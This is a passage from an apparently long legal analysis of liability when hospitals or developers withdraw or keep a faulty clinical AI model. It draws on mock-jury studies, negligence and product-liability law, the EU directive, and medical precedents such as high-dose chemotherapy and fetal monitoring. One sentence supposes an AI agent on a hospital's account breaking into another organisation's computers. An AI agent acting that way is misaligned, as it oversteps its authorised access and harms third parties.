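The third and fourth stories differ only in the hospital's motive, so comparing them would show whether jurors give the hospital credit for acting on safety grounds. The fifth adds the evidence that would most help a patient's lawyer. Comparing the last two would come closest to the medical director's choice, in which either stopping or continuing could lead to a lawsuit.

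Participants should judge the hospital separately from the radiologist, who may have had no say in the shutdown. The list of parties jurors can blame seems to affect how they divide fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 mock jurors divided fault among a victim, the AI's user, its deployer and the AI system. About a third gave the AI some of the blame. After hearing that an AI system cannot legally bear fault, these jurors often moved that blame to the user and the victim.

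The experiment would need more people than Bernstein's, which had about 130 per version, enough to detect a gap of about 17 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap, it would need roughly 370 people per version, or about 2,200 for all six.

### From mock verdicts to real ones

Even a large experiment would leave out much of what happens in a trial. Mock jurors read a short text, while real jurors may listen for days to experts who contradict each other. Tobia and colleagues note that jurors might systematically defer to experts who favour AI, an effect that cannot be detected with a written story. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, though lawyers base settlements partly on what they expect a jury would do.

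The stories also leave out causation, which could decide a lawsuit over a withdrawn model. Tacconelli and colleagues, for instance, told participants that the doctor's decision had undoubtedly harmed the patient.

Real jurors also deliberate, which could enlarge or shrink the effect. If 56.3% of people favour the patient, as in the brain-bleed story without AI, about 56% of randomly chosen twelve-person juries would start with a majority for the patient. If 72.9% favour the patient, as when the AI flagged the bleed, about 92% of juries would start that way. So if the first majority usually prevails, the 17-point difference among individuals grows to about 36 points among juries. But the effect could shrink if, for instance, one juror persuades the rest that AI makes mistakes.

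### Insurers and the doctors' lobby

Froomkin and colleagues expected malpractice insurers to insist on AI once it outperformed doctors. But insurers base premiums largely on past claims, and few of those involve AI. Richard E. Anderson, who runs The Doctors Company, the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, had seen almost no AI-related lawsuits by June 2026, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). Insurers therefore have little basis for charging a doctor more or less for working without AI. Anderson warned instead that a doctor who follows AI advice that departs from standard care may be in legal jeopardy. The 2023 mock jurors rated such a doctor slightly lower than one who followed standard advice, but no lower than one who rejected the unusual advice.

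The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' group, wants legislators to move some of the liability away from doctors. Its October 2026 framework divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. It also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which are contract terms about who pays if someone sues (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA argues that much of how AI is built and deployed is outside doctors' control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

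In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to shield doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a specific product, the AMA would hold that organisation responsible for any resulting harmful errors. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, Bettelheim (2026) contrasts this with an Alabama wrongful-death case over a heart-screening tool. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

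Of these proposals, making hospitals pay for the errors of a model they require would give the medical director a strong reason to turn off a faulty one. Disclosure would give juries the error rates that changed many mock jurors' minds in Bernstein's brain-bleed case. But the shield covers injuries that an AI product causes, so it would not help a radiologist whose patient sues because the product was off. If legislators adopted the shield without a matching safe harbour for suspending a model, doctors would have a new reason to want the model left on.

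## Does a duty to use a model survive evidence that it is unsafe?

Negligence law gives the medical director a good answer to the hospital's lawyers, because it judges a hospital on what it knew, or should have known, when it acted. Any duty to use the model rested on evidence that the model helped patients, so evidence that it harms them ought to weaken or end the duty.

English courts use this principle to protect defendants from being judged with hindsight. Berz cites *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) for the rule that nobody is liable for a risk that was unknown at the time. Patients whose tumours the model missed before the audit would therefore have a weak claim, unless the hospital should have looked for the fault sooner. If a defendant knows more than its peers, courts judge it by what it knows. The hospital must therefore act on its own audit even if all the neighbouring hospitals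 still trust the model. Those hospitals may still have a duty to use the model until they hear about the fault.

If the audit had found that the model made radiologists worse at reading everyone's scans, the duty to use it would end. The model would no longer reduce the probability of harm, so by Hand's reasoning it would not justify any burden, and a hospital that kept using it would be negligent. The national guideline would be a weak defense because, as Berz notes, following guidance does not protect a doctor when the guidance is demonstrably flawed.

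The actual fault is harder to deal with, because the model fails one group of patients and helps the rest.

### Worse for some patients, better for most

Suppose that 600 of the patients the hospital scans in a year have lung cancer, and that 60 of those have scarred lungs. Radiologists working alone miss one cancer in five in both groups. With the model, they miss one in ten when the lungs are clear and one in two when the lungs are scarred. These invented figures give the following numbers of missed cancers:

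| Choice | Clear lungs (540 cancers) | Scarred lungs (60 cancers) | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model for everyone | 54 | 30 | 84 |
| Withdraw it fully | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Restrict it to clear lungs | 54 | 12 | 66 |

Even with its fault, the model is better than no model, so evidence that it is unsafe for some patients does not end the duty to use it for others.

Keeping the model for everyone would probably be negligent towards the patients with scarred lungs. It raises their chance of a missed cancer from 20% to 50%, and the hospital could easily avoid this by having radiologists read those scans without it. Restricting the model to other patients would miss the fewest cancers overall, which weakens the defence that keeping it for everyone misses 36 fewer than withdrawing it. The hospital would also have to tell the patients with scarred lungs about the fault. Under *Montgomery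 v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), English doctors must disclose risks that a reasonable patient would consider significant, and Berz thinks a known weakness in the patient's own group can be such a risk. Most patients who heard about it would ask for a reading without the model, so disclosure would lead to something close to a restriction anyway.

Full withdrawal would lead to 54 more missed cancers a year than restriction, all in patients with clear lungs. One of those patients could argue that a reasonable hospital would have kept the model on for them. In England, the hospital could reply under *Bolam* that, after an update had introduced one serious fault, responsible radiologists would turn the model off until they had checked for others. This is a good argument for a short pause, since a week of checking would mean about one more missed cancer, but it becomes a poor one after six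 months in which nobody has found a second fault. Full withdrawal would lead to fewer missed cancers than restriction only if the model missed more than twice as many cancers in clear lungs as the audit suggested.

Restriction is the easiest choice to defend if staff can recognise patients with scarred lungs before the model affects the reading. Even if they recognised only half of these patients, the hospital would miss about 75 cancers, fewer than under either alternative.

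Berz reaches a similar result from *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a cricket club was not liable to a woman hit by a ball outside the ground, and did not have to stop playing, because the chance of such an injury was so small. Berz infers that a small risk may not require a hospital with reasonable safeguards to discontinue a beneficial AI system *entirely*. That supports leaving the model on for clear lungs, but not for scarred lungs, where it causes 18 extra misses in 60 cancers.

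The figures also affect who could prove causation. The comparison assumes that, in each group, the better method catches every cancer that the worse method would catch. If the hospital keeps the model for everyone, unaided radiologists would have caught 18 of the 30 cancers it misses in scarred lungs, or 60%. Each of those 30 patients can say that, more likely than not, an unaided radiologist would have caught their cancer. If the hospital withdraws the model fully, the model would have caught 54 of the 108 cancers missed in clear lungs. That is exactly half, and the patients need more than half. Berz describes a "doubling of the risk" test that an English court has considered for such problems, and it gives much the same answer. Keeping the model multiplies the risk of a missed cancer in scarred lungs by two and a half, while withdrawing it only doubles the risk in clear lungs.

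A patient with clear lungs could still meet the more-likely-than-not standard by having the stored model tested on their own scan. Both groups would also have to prove that an earlier diagnosis would have changed the outcome. But an audit gives patients harmed by a model evidence they usually lack, so keeping the model in use carries much more legal risk after the audit than before it.

### When experts dispute the warning

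Suppose that instead of an audit, the hospital has one small study reporting the fault, and the developer disputes it. If the study is right, using the model on scarred lungs adds 18 missed cancers a year. If it is wrong, and the model works as well on scarred lungs as on clear ones, radiologists using it miss 6 of the 60 cancers instead of 12. Let *q* be the probability that the study is right. The hospital should stop using the model for this group when

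*18 × q > 6 × (1 − q)*

which is true whenever *q* is above one in four. So the hospital should act on a warning that is probably wrong, because the harm if it is right is three times the benefit if it is wrong.

Negligence law may not excuse a hospital as readily as this calculation suggests. Berz wants a doctor who doesn't use an endorsed tool to have evidence for that choice, not "mere unease". A small study should count as evidence even if it later proves wrong. Nurses' reports that the model has been behaving oddly might not count, although they can be the first sign of a fault.

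The law at least tolerates people who wait for more evidence before withdrawing a product. Bexis (2024), who writes about drug and device litigation from the defence side, quotes the Supreme Court of California's ruling in *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993). A few studies had linked an over-the-counter medicine to a serious risk. The FDA wanted further studies and thought warnings were enough in the meantime. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable for leaving the medicine on the market, and gave the FDA's view serious weight without treating it as binding.

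*Ramirez* protected a company that kept selling, so it does not establish that a company that stopped early would also have avoided liability. But *Bolam* would probably protect an English hospital whether it kept using a model or paused it, so the hospital has considerable freedom to pause while experts disagree. It has less freedom once larger studies are available, whether they suggest the model is safe or unsafe.

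### A model that helps patients and endangers other people

Now suppose the model reads every patient's scan well, halving the number of missed cancers, but is a general-purpose model that people outside the hospital also use. Security researchers discover that it can help someone with little training make a biological weapon. If the hospital stopped using the model, none of its patients would get a better diagnosis, and some would get a worse one.

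A clinician's duty of care runs to the patient. Section 315 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* sets out the general American rule that nobody has a duty to control a third person's conduct unless they have a special relationship with that person or with the likely victim. Pennsylvania case law reproduced by PATLA, a trial lawyers' association, follows this rule. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a therapist's relationship with a dangerous patient created a duty to protect the woman he had threatened. A hospital plainly owes its patients reasonable care, but it probably owes no duty to the victims of a stranger who misuses the model elsewhere, because it has no special relationship with the stranger or the victims.

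Switching the model off at one hospital would also do almost nothing for public safety, because the people misusing the model have their own access to it. But the hospital would then miss 60 more cancers a year.

Under Hand's formula, harm to outsiders can count as part of the burden. In the earlier example, a hospital spent $40 a scan to avoid $150 of expected harm. If each scan also imposed more than $110 of expected harm on the public, the hospital could reasonably go without the model. But the danger here comes from the model being available to so many people, and reading one more scan adds practically nothing to that danger. The calculation is therefore useful to a developer or government deciding whether anyone should have access, but it offers little help to a hospital deciding about its own scans.

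Doctors sometimes withhold a benefit from a patient for the sake of other people. For example, they hold back some antibiotics partly to slow the spread of resistant bacteria, usually under shared guidelines and when the patient would gain little. English negligence law also leaves some room for this, because judges weigh the social utility of the defendant's conduct. Still, a radiologist who switched off a useful model on their own initiative, out of concern for the public, would be asking a court to excuse a real injury to a patient in exchange for a tiny reduction in risk to strangers. Disclosure would not solve the problem either, because patients can accept risks only for themselves.

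The hospital is in a much better position if someone else decides to stop the model's use. If the developer withdraws the model, or a government orders it to, the hospital can say that the tool was unavailable, an excuse Berz accepts. Public danger can therefore end a duty to use the model without any clinician having to put strangers ahead of patients. If the misuse comes from the general public, the developer may not have to cut off the hospital, since it could keep serving approved users.

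None of this applies if the hospital's own use of the model causes the harm. If an AI agent running on the hospital's account broke into another organisation's computers, the hospital could not describe the break-in as a stranger's misuse, and the injured organisation would have a far more direct claim against the hospital.

### Liability for stopping

A justified withdrawal can still be done carelessly. In American law, a doctor commits patient abandonment by ending treatment that a patient still needs without giving reasonable notice or a chance to find another doctor. A hospital that turns off a scan-reading model hasn't abandoned anyone as long as radiologists keep reading the scans. An abandonment claim would be stronger if the model provided most of a service, such as monitoring heart patients at home, and the hospital ended that service suddenly.

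A related rule covers those who voluntarily provide a protective service. The Erie Railroad kept a watchman at a busy crossing in Cleveland, although no statute required one. One day he gave no warning until it was too late, and a train hit a truck and injured a passenger named Stewart. Stewart knew about the watchman and had taken the lack of a warning to mean that it was safe to cross. In *Erie R. Co. v. Stewart* (1930), the Sixth Circuit majority held that a railway may not discontinue such a practice without taking reasonable care to warn people of the change.

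The majority thought that a traveller who had never heard of the watchman would have a weaker claim. Judge Tuttle, who agreed with the result, argued that the railway's duty should not depend on what a particular traveller knew. Many patients don't know that an AI model helps to read their scans, so on the majority's view they could not claim to have relied on it.

In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to a lighthouse. A tug went aground on Chandeleur Island, and seawater did about $63,000 of damage to its cargo of fertiliser. The claimants alleged that the light had failed because the Coast Guard had not checked its wiring properly. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the government could be liable. The Coast Guard did not have to provide a lighthouse, but once sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working,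 to notice if it went out, and then to repair it or warn that it was out.

Because the hospital can choose between repairing and warning, the medical director can turn the model off, provided that the hospital tells the people who depend on it. They include the doctors who refer patients and the radiologists, who need to know that the absence of marks on a scan is no longer evidence that the patient is healthy. The rule is at least as hard on a hospital that leaves the model on and says nothing as on one that turns it off without warning. A lighthouse that has gone out without warning is dangerous because sailors take the darkness for open water, and radiologists may similarly take an unmarked scan of scarred lungs for a healthy one.

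However, notice helps a patient less than it helps a ship's captain. A captain who knows the light is out can navigate by other means or wait for morning, but a patient can't read their own scan, so a warning helps only if they can get a second reading or go to another hospital. If there is nowhere else to go, reasonable care may require a slower withdrawal or extra radiologists.

The later Restatements, which are summaries of American case law that courts often follow but don't have to, generalise the rule. Under section 323 of the second Restatement, quoted in the Kansas Courts' *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream*, someone who undertakes to protect another person is liable for carelessness that increases the risk or that causes harm through that person's reliance. Section 43 of the third Restatement extends this to services that protect a third person, so it might cover a developer whose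 model protects a hospital's patients. According to the wording in *Torts inspection by liability insurer* (2014), it is enough if the hospital, the patient "or another" relied on the service. A family doctor who stopped ordering follow-up scans because the hospital's reports had become dependable could be that other person.

Section 43 also measures any increase in risk against the risk "which existed without the undertaking". If the radiologists still miss one cancer in five, a full withdrawal returns patients to the risk they faced before the hospital had the model. If the radiologists have lost practice and now miss one in four, they miss 150 cancers instead of 120, and patients are worse off than if the hospital had never used the model. The comparison would matter more to the developer than to the hospital, which owes its patients reasonable care whether or not it bought a model.

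Patients have also tried to make a manufacturer resume a treatment. In 2003 the drug company Amgen began a trial of GDNF, an experimental drug for Parkinson's disease that an implanted pump delivered to the brain. According to Pharmaceutical Executive's *People vs Amgen*, the consent form let the 34 participants choose another 24 months of treatment, but also let the company end the study for scientific reasons. Amgen halted the study because it feared the drug could cause permanent harm, according to FDAnews' *Amgen Halts GDNF Study Following Complete Review of Phase II Trial Data*. Patients who believed the drug was helping them sued in 2005.

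In the Kentucky case, Judge Joseph Hood refused to order Amgen to keep providing its drug. The Los Angeles Times' *Amgen Wins Drug Suit Ruling* reported that Hood thought forcing a company to provide a drug it considered potentially harmful would not serve the public interest. The Sixth Circuit upheld his decision in *Abney v. Amgen, Inc* (2006). LexBlog notes that American drug manufacturers may stop supplying an investigational drug for any reason.

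*Abney* is reassuring for a developer that withdraws a model on safety grounds against its users' wishes. But the drug was experimental, and a court might be less deferential about an established product on which thousands of patients depend. Danger to outsiders could also count directly in a case like *Abney*, because American judges consider the public interest and harm to other people when deciding whether to order a company to keep supplying something. A claim for damages, by contrast, centres on the patient who was hurt.

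### What an American developer owes after the sale

The developer will often know about a fault before the hospital does. American law then requires the developer to do more to warn about the fault than to withdraw the model.

The duty to warn was at issue in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012). In 2006 Roderick Jenks fell off the back of a golf car at a racetrack and was seriously hurt. Three years earlier, the family of someone who had died in a similar fall had asked the manufacturer, Textron, to put a warning on the back of its cars. The claimants said that Textron did so only in 2008. The court predicted that New Hampshire would recognise a duty to warn after a sale, as section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* sets out. A seller has this duty if four things are true:

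- It knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- It can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
- It can reach them with a warning, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

A manufacturer of golf cars may struggle to find the current owner of a vehicle it sold years ago, and the developer of a downloadable model may not know who is using it. But a developer that runs its model on its own servers knows its customers and can write to all of them in an afternoon, so the burden of warning them is small and even a moderate risk should be enough to require a warning. A warning, like the hospital's own audit, fixes the date from which the hospital knew about the fault.

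The duty to recall is much narrower. Under section 11 of the same Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government specifically ordered the recall or the seller started one voluntarily, and the seller then handled it unreasonably. The drafters thought government agencies could better gather the necessary data, and feared that manufacturers would face huge costs if they had to recall older models after every safety improvement. Bexis lists rulings from dozens of states, on products from forklifts to catheters, that reject any wider duty. Bexis sides with manufacturers, but the list includes rulings from the highest courts of New York, Illinois and Michigan.

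This gives a developer an awkward incentive to send a warning and leave the model running rather than recall it. The warning probably satisfies its duties after the sale, whereas beginning a recall creates a new duty to carry the recall out with care. But Medmarc's *Post-Sale Duties* points out that a later warning does not absolve a company that sold a product that was already defective.

Section 11 may also fit AI badly. It assumes that the seller no longer has the product and would have to retrieve it in a recall. But a developer that hosts a model supplies it again every time a hospital sends in a scan. If the developer knows about the fault and keeps processing scans, a patient could argue that it is still supplying a defective product, which is a much older and stronger claim than failure to recall. However, American courts have been reluctant to treat health software as a product,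 so the patient might have to prove ordinary negligence instead.

### The European rules from 9 December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), removes that doubt by defining software as a product. It applies to products that companies first supply or put into service in the EU from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, but Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that a later substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones. A developer that makes major changes to its model every few months could come under the new rules quite soon.

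An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A developer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. If the product stays under the developer's control, that time includes the whole period of control. A developer can therefore be liable in 2029 for a hosted model that seemed safe in 2027, if new research has by then made the defect discoverable.

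A manufacturer can normally also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence is unavailable if the defect results from software, or the lack of a safety update, within the manufacturer's control. The developer of the chest-scan model therefore could not avoid liability by blaming the latest update, or by leaving the fault unfixed and pointing out that the original version had worked.

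The directive makes it easier to sue over a model that remains in use. Courts must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence when the directive requires it. They must also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely. The developer may rebut these presumptions. They don't help a patient sue a hospital for missing a cancer because it had switched the model off, since the directive covers injuries from defective products and leaves negligence to national law. The directive mostly doesn't apply to hospitals unless they develop a model for their own use or substantially modify someone else's.

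The directive may also help victims of misuse. It lets anyone injured by a defective product claim compensation, whether or not they used it, and the developer's liability to them is not reduced because a third party contributed to the harm. Someone injured by a criminal who used the model would still have to prove that the model was defective, perhaps because it lacked safeguards that the public was entitled to expect. If they could, European law would give the developer a much stronger financial reason to withdraw a model that is useful to its users but dangerous to others than section 315 gives an American developer.

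Some of the directive's other provisions could discourage withdrawal. Courts must take any recall into account when deciding whether a product was defective, so recalling a model gives claimants evidence. Stopping a service can even make a product defective, because the directive treats a digital service as a component if the product can't perform one of its functions without it. Suppose an insulin pump relies on a remote AI model to set its doses, and the developer shuts the model down because of a security flaw. If the pump then stops delivering insulin, patients could argue that the shutdown made it defective. The companies would be much safer from such claims if the pump switched to a fixed dosing schedule whenever it lost contact with the model.

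## Have legal pressures kept doubtful medical practices in use before?

American juries and legislators have at times pushed doctors or insurers towards a treatment or test of doubtful value. These episodes show what happened when better evidence arrived, which gives some idea of whether a duty to use AI would outlast the evidence for it. Habit, money and hope, as well as legal pressure, kept the practices going.

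### A cancer treatment with juries behind it

By 1989 some American doctors were treating breast cancer with two to ten times the usual dose of chemotherapy. Doses that high destroy the bone marrow, which makes blood cells, so the doctors first removed some of the patient's own marrow or stem cells and put them back afterwards. GAO's *Health Insurance* (1996), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the treatment spread. The treatment cost $80,000 to more than $150,000, compared with $15,000 to $40,000 for ordinary chemotherapy, and killed a higher share of patients. Hospitals could offer it without FDA approval because it was a procedure, not a drug.

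Nelene Fox, a Californian, learned in 1991 that she had breast cancer at age 38. Chemotherapy did not stop the cancer from spreading to her bone marrow, and her doctors said a transplant was her only hope. Her insurer, Health Net, refused to pay because it considered the treatment experimental. According to the Los Angeles Times (1994), she had the transplant with $212,000 in donations and died eight months later.

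In December 1993 a jury awarded her family $12 million in compensation and $77 million in punitive damages, after their lawyer argued that Health Net had denied the transplant to save money. Health Net's lawyer said the company's net worth was $57 million, according to Deseret News' *Jury awards $89.1 million over denial of transplant* (1993). The two sides settled the following year.

The suit was for breach of contract over an insurer's refusal to pay. Policies generally excluded experimental treatments but often did not clearly define the term, and state courts tended to side with the patient.

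In 1995 GAO interviewed officials at 12 insurers. Eleven said the treatment was experimental or not yet standard, yet all 12 insurers paid for it. Nine mentioned lawsuits or the threat of them, and five of those put legal concerns among their most important reasons for paying. Six had been through a lawsuit before they changed their policy.

Law was clearly a large influence, but insurers had been paying for many transplants before the Fox verdict. GAO cites a study of 533 women in clinical trials who asked for coverage between 1989 and 1992. Insurers approved 77% of them at the first request. Seven of the 12 insurers also gave the early medical evidence as a main reason for paying. Small studies had shown longer survival, though perhaps only because doctors had chosen healthier patients for the transplant. Dying patients wanted the treatment, and hospitals could make a lot of money from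 it. The number of breast cancer patients who received it rose from about 522 in 1989 to about 4,000 in 1994.

Legislators acted fairly late. By June 1995 at least seven states had passed laws on coverage, most of which applied whether or not the patient was in a clinical trial. In September 1994 the federal government ordered its employees' insurers to pay for the treatment as well. Officials admitted that the evidence was mixed, and said they acted largely because so many insurers already covered it. State mandates applied to most customers of three of the 12 insurers, and only one of those three said it would otherwise have refused to pay.

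John Erban and colleagues surveyed the ten Massachusetts institutions that had performed autologous bone marrow transplants (ABMT), and found no apparent acceleration in their use after the state's insurance coverage mandate took effect in April 1994. Oncology News International's *Mandated ABMT Coverage May Not Lead to More Procedures* also reports an objection from Sam Turner, a lawyer for the American Society of Clinical Oncology, that the 1994 total was almost 40% above that for 1993 and that insurers might have started paying while legislators were still debating the bill. The data cover only one state and a few years, so the mandate may or may not have increased use.

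### How coverage delayed the evidence

The best way to find out whether the transplants worked was to assign women at random to a transplant or to conventional chemotherapy. But a woman who believed a transplant was her best hope had little reason to join a trial that might not give her one when her insurer would pay for a transplant outside it. GAO reported an estimate that only about 5% of the breast cancer patients receiving transplants were in randomised trials. Two of the three large trials sponsored by the National Cancer Institute were recruiting at about half the expected rate, and a fourth trial had closed for lack of patients.

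The law's most harmful effect was probably to slow the research that could show doctors they should stop using the treatment. Lawsuits and mandates did this by helping to make the treatment widely available.

Results from five trials finally came out in 1999. According to California Healthline's *Breast Cancer*, three found no significant difference between the treatments, and one found that transplants delayed relapse without lengthening life. The fifth found a large gain in survival but later proved fraudulent.

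Use then fell sharply, at least where records are available. *House Bill 2426 and Senate Bill 991* (2008), by Virginia's Special Advisory Commission on Mandated Health Insurance Benefits, reports that Virginia Commonwealth University's hospitals gave 345 women with breast cancer these transplants, mostly between 1991 and 1999, with the last in 2001. Estimates of the number of women treated nationwide range from more than 15,000 to about 42,680, and one article that the commission cites estimated 600 premature deaths.

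### The laws outlived the treatment

Virginia's mandate was still in force when the commission reported in January 2008, more than six years after the university's last such transplant. The commission had opposed a mandate when legislators first proposed one in 1992, because it doubted the treatment worked, but supported one in 1994 after more favourable reports. In 2007 it voted for repeal. By then insurers were getting hardly any claims. Eight companies reported 62 claims over five years, but six of them later found that 47 were coding errors or were for other diseases or treatment in clinical trials.

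The Virginia General Assembly repealed the mandate in 2008. Minnesota enacted one in 1995 and repealed it in 2004, according to Minnesota Statutes' *Breast cancer coverage* (2002). Other states did not repeal theirs. The Massachusetts legislature's website still listed two such mandates in 2026, *Section 47R* for insurance policies and *Section 4O* for medical service agreements. FindLaw shows Missouri's requirement to offer the coverage as current in January 2025.

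Doctors stopped performing the transplants while laws supporting them were still in force, which counts against the idea that a legal duty will keep a practice in use. But those laws required insurers to pay for transplants or offer coverage, and did not require doctors to perform them. An oncologist who read the trial results could give the next patient conventional chemotherapy instead without breaking any law.

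A law that made insurers pay for AI readings of chest scans would similarly leave the medical director free to turn the model off. A law requiring hospitals to use AI on every scan would take away that freedom, and removing it could take years. Virginia's legislators took about nine years after the 1999 trials to remove a mandate that almost nobody defended, though they might well have moved faster if it had forced doctors to harm people.

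### The monitor that stayed

Obstetricians have kept using continuous electronic fetal monitoring even though it failed in its main purpose, which was to detect babies short of oxygen early enough to prevent brain damage. The monitor records the baby's heart rate throughout labour. The alternative is for a midwife or nurse to listen to the heart at intervals.

*How does electronic fetal heart rate monitoring affect labor and delivery outcomes?* (2010) summarises a Cochrane review that pooled the randomised trials. Compared with listening to the baby's heartbeat at intervals, continuous monitoring halved the risk of seizures in newborns but had no effect on rates of cerebral palsy or death. It also raised caesareans by 66% and births by forceps or suction by 16%. Seizures are rare, so doctors would have to monitor about 628 women to prevent one.

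Those trials make it hard to justify using the monitor for every birth, yet its use remains routine. They don't show that the monitor is useless, and some parents would accept a higher chance of surgery to avoid a seizure. Nelson, Sartwelle and Rouse argue in the *BMJ* that the monitor and the litigation around it are partly responsible for high caesarean rates. A third of American babies and a quarter of English ones are born by caesarean.

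Lawsuits could keep continuous fetal monitoring in use. The parents of a child with cerebral palsy may need money for lifelong care, and their lawyer can tell a jury that a continuous recording would have revealed the danger. A mother who had an unnecessary caesarean will find it much harder to prove that it was unnecessary, and her loss is usually smaller. A hospital worried about being sued therefore monitors every woman in labour and performs a caesarean when in doubt.

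This explains why fear of lawsuits would matter, but it doesn't measure how much it does. Hospitals may also keep the monitor for other reasons. One nurse can watch several recordings on a screen, whereas listening at intervals requires someone to visit each bedside repeatedly, and a generation of staff has trained on the monitor. English negligence cases go before judges who apply *Bolam*, so American juries can't fully explain high caesarean rates. The trials show that the monitor has lasted without delivering its main benefit, but they don't show whether hospitals would give it up if nobody could sue.

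### A lawsuit over a test that a doctor discussed

Daniel Merenstein's experience suggests that a new guideline may not be enough to end a practice that fear of juries keeps going. In July 1999 Merenstein, then in his final year of training as a family doctor in Virginia, examined a 53-year-old man. Merenstein writes in *Winners and Losers* (2004) that he explained the risks and benefits of screening for prostate cancer and noted the discussion in the man's chart. The man did not have the screening test, which measures a protein called PSA in the blood. Another doctor later ordered the test without discussing the risks and benefits, and the man turned out to have incurable cancer.

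Nearly all the national guidelines recommended what Merenstein said he had done, because PSA screening can lead to harmful treatment of cancers that would never have caused problems. The patient's lawyer argued that he should simply have ordered the test. Four Virginia doctors testified that they tested men over 50 without discussing the test with them first, and Merenstein thought that more than half of doctors probably did the same. In June 2003 the jury cleared Merenstein but found the training programme liable for $1 million.

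This is one side's account of one trial. The patient denied that the discussion had taken place, and jurors who believed him might have blamed the programme for failing to have it. Still, the judge let the lawyer put local custom ahead of national guidelines, and the lawyer used "evidence-based medicine" as an insult.

The same thing could happen to a hospital that withdrew a model. Suppose the body that writes the national guideline stops recommending the chest-scan model and the medical director turns it off, but neighbouring hospitals keep using it. In a state that judges doctors by custom, a patient's lawyer could call four radiologists to testify that they would never read a scan without it. The new guideline would help the hospital's defence, but the jury could still side with the radiologists.

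Merenstein admits that the lawsuit changed how he practised. In the year before the trial he stopped discussing the risks of screening, ordered more tests and referred more patients to specialists. Doctors call this defensive medicine, meaning care they give mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

His former colleagues changed much less. Researchers had already been studying how doctors at the same practice talked to men about PSA tests. *How Physicians Approach Prostate Cancer Screening Before and After Losing a Lawsuit* (Krist, Woolf and Johnson, 2007) compared 180 patients seen before the whole practice knew of the lawsuit with 165 seen after Merenstein's article came out. Patients reported no significant change in who made the decision or how long they discussed it. The share who had the test rose from 84% to 90%, although PSA testing among American men over 40 did not rise over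 roughly the same period. The share of visits in which the *doctor* reported making the decision alone rose from 3.3% to 11.1%.

If losing a lawsuit strongly affected doctors, the effect should have shown up at this practice. Testing increased only slightly, and the lawsuit may not have caused the increase. But the testing rate was already 84%, so it could not rise much further, and Krist and colleagues could not tell whether doctors had begun to describe the test more favourably. Krist was also a part-owner of the practice.

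### When states changed the standard

Better evidence on cause and effect comes from American states that replaced the locality rule with a national standard for all their doctors at once. The states made this change at different times, so researchers can compare how doctors behaved before and after it. Incomes and technology also affect how often doctors operate, but they are unlikely to shift in each state just when its courts change the rule.

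Michael Frakes, a law professor and economist, found in a 2013 study that state rates of caesareans and other procedures moved towards the national rate once courts adopted a national standard of care. *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (Frakes, Frank and Seabury, 2015) found the same convergence for surgery in general, using county records.

Convergence can raise or lower the rate of a procedure. If surgeons across the country perform some operation on 20 people in every 10,000, a county with a rate of 28 would tend to come down after the change of rule, and a county with a rate of 12 would tend to go up. The law can therefore help end unnecessary surgery in one place and cause it in another.

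Changing the standard may also matter more than changing how much money is at stake, because it alters which choice is legally safe. Frakes and Jena found that malpractice pressure by itself had only a limited effect on the quality of care, and suggested that this was because the law mostly holds doctors to what their profession already does. Much of the earlier research had looked at caps on damages. A cap reduces the cost of losing a case, but a doctor who follows custom doesn't expect to lose.

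These studies have limits. States that changed the rule may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not observe. Frakes, Frank and Seabury (2017) found that national standards also affected which doctors practised where, so part of the convergence may come from surgeons moving rather than changing how they practise. None of the studies followed a practice after evidence had shown it to be dangerous, so they show that doctors respond to the legal standard, but not how quickly doctors would drop an unsafe practice.

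A national standard protects a hospital that wants to withdraw a model if most of the country has already stopped using it, even when neighbouring hospitals have not. But if the hospitals in one region are the first to discover a fault in a model and all turn it off, a national standard might count against them until other regions followed, whereas a local standard would protect them.

### Which pattern would AI follow?

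AI would probably follow the transplant pattern if the law required insurers to pay for a model but left doctors free not to use it, and if doctors had an alternative immediately available. Somebody would also have to produce convincing evidence that the model did harm, which could be difficult once every hospital uses it. The transplant trials had a comparison group of women who received conventional chemotherapy. A hospital could keep a similar comparison going by having radiologists read a small random sample of scans without the model. But a patient in that sample whose tumour they missed might sue, so a duty to adopt the model could discourage hospitals from running the comparison that would reveal a fault.

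The fetal monitor is a more worrying precedent. A model would resemble it if not using the model gave a few patients an obvious grievance, while the harm from using it was spread across many people who could not trace it to the model. For example, the chest-scan model might find slightly more tumours but send hundreds of healthy people for biopsies. Few of them would sue, and the hospital would save on staff. The scarred-lung fault is different, because the audit shows which patients the model harms.

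Merenstein's problem would arise if experts turned against a model before most hospitals stopped using it. That is quite likely in the first weeks after a warning, when a pause could do the most good. The problem would matter less if the developer withdrew the model from everyone at once, because radiologists could then no longer testify that hospitals like theirs were still using it.

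## Can contracts or statutes force a supplier to keep a model running?

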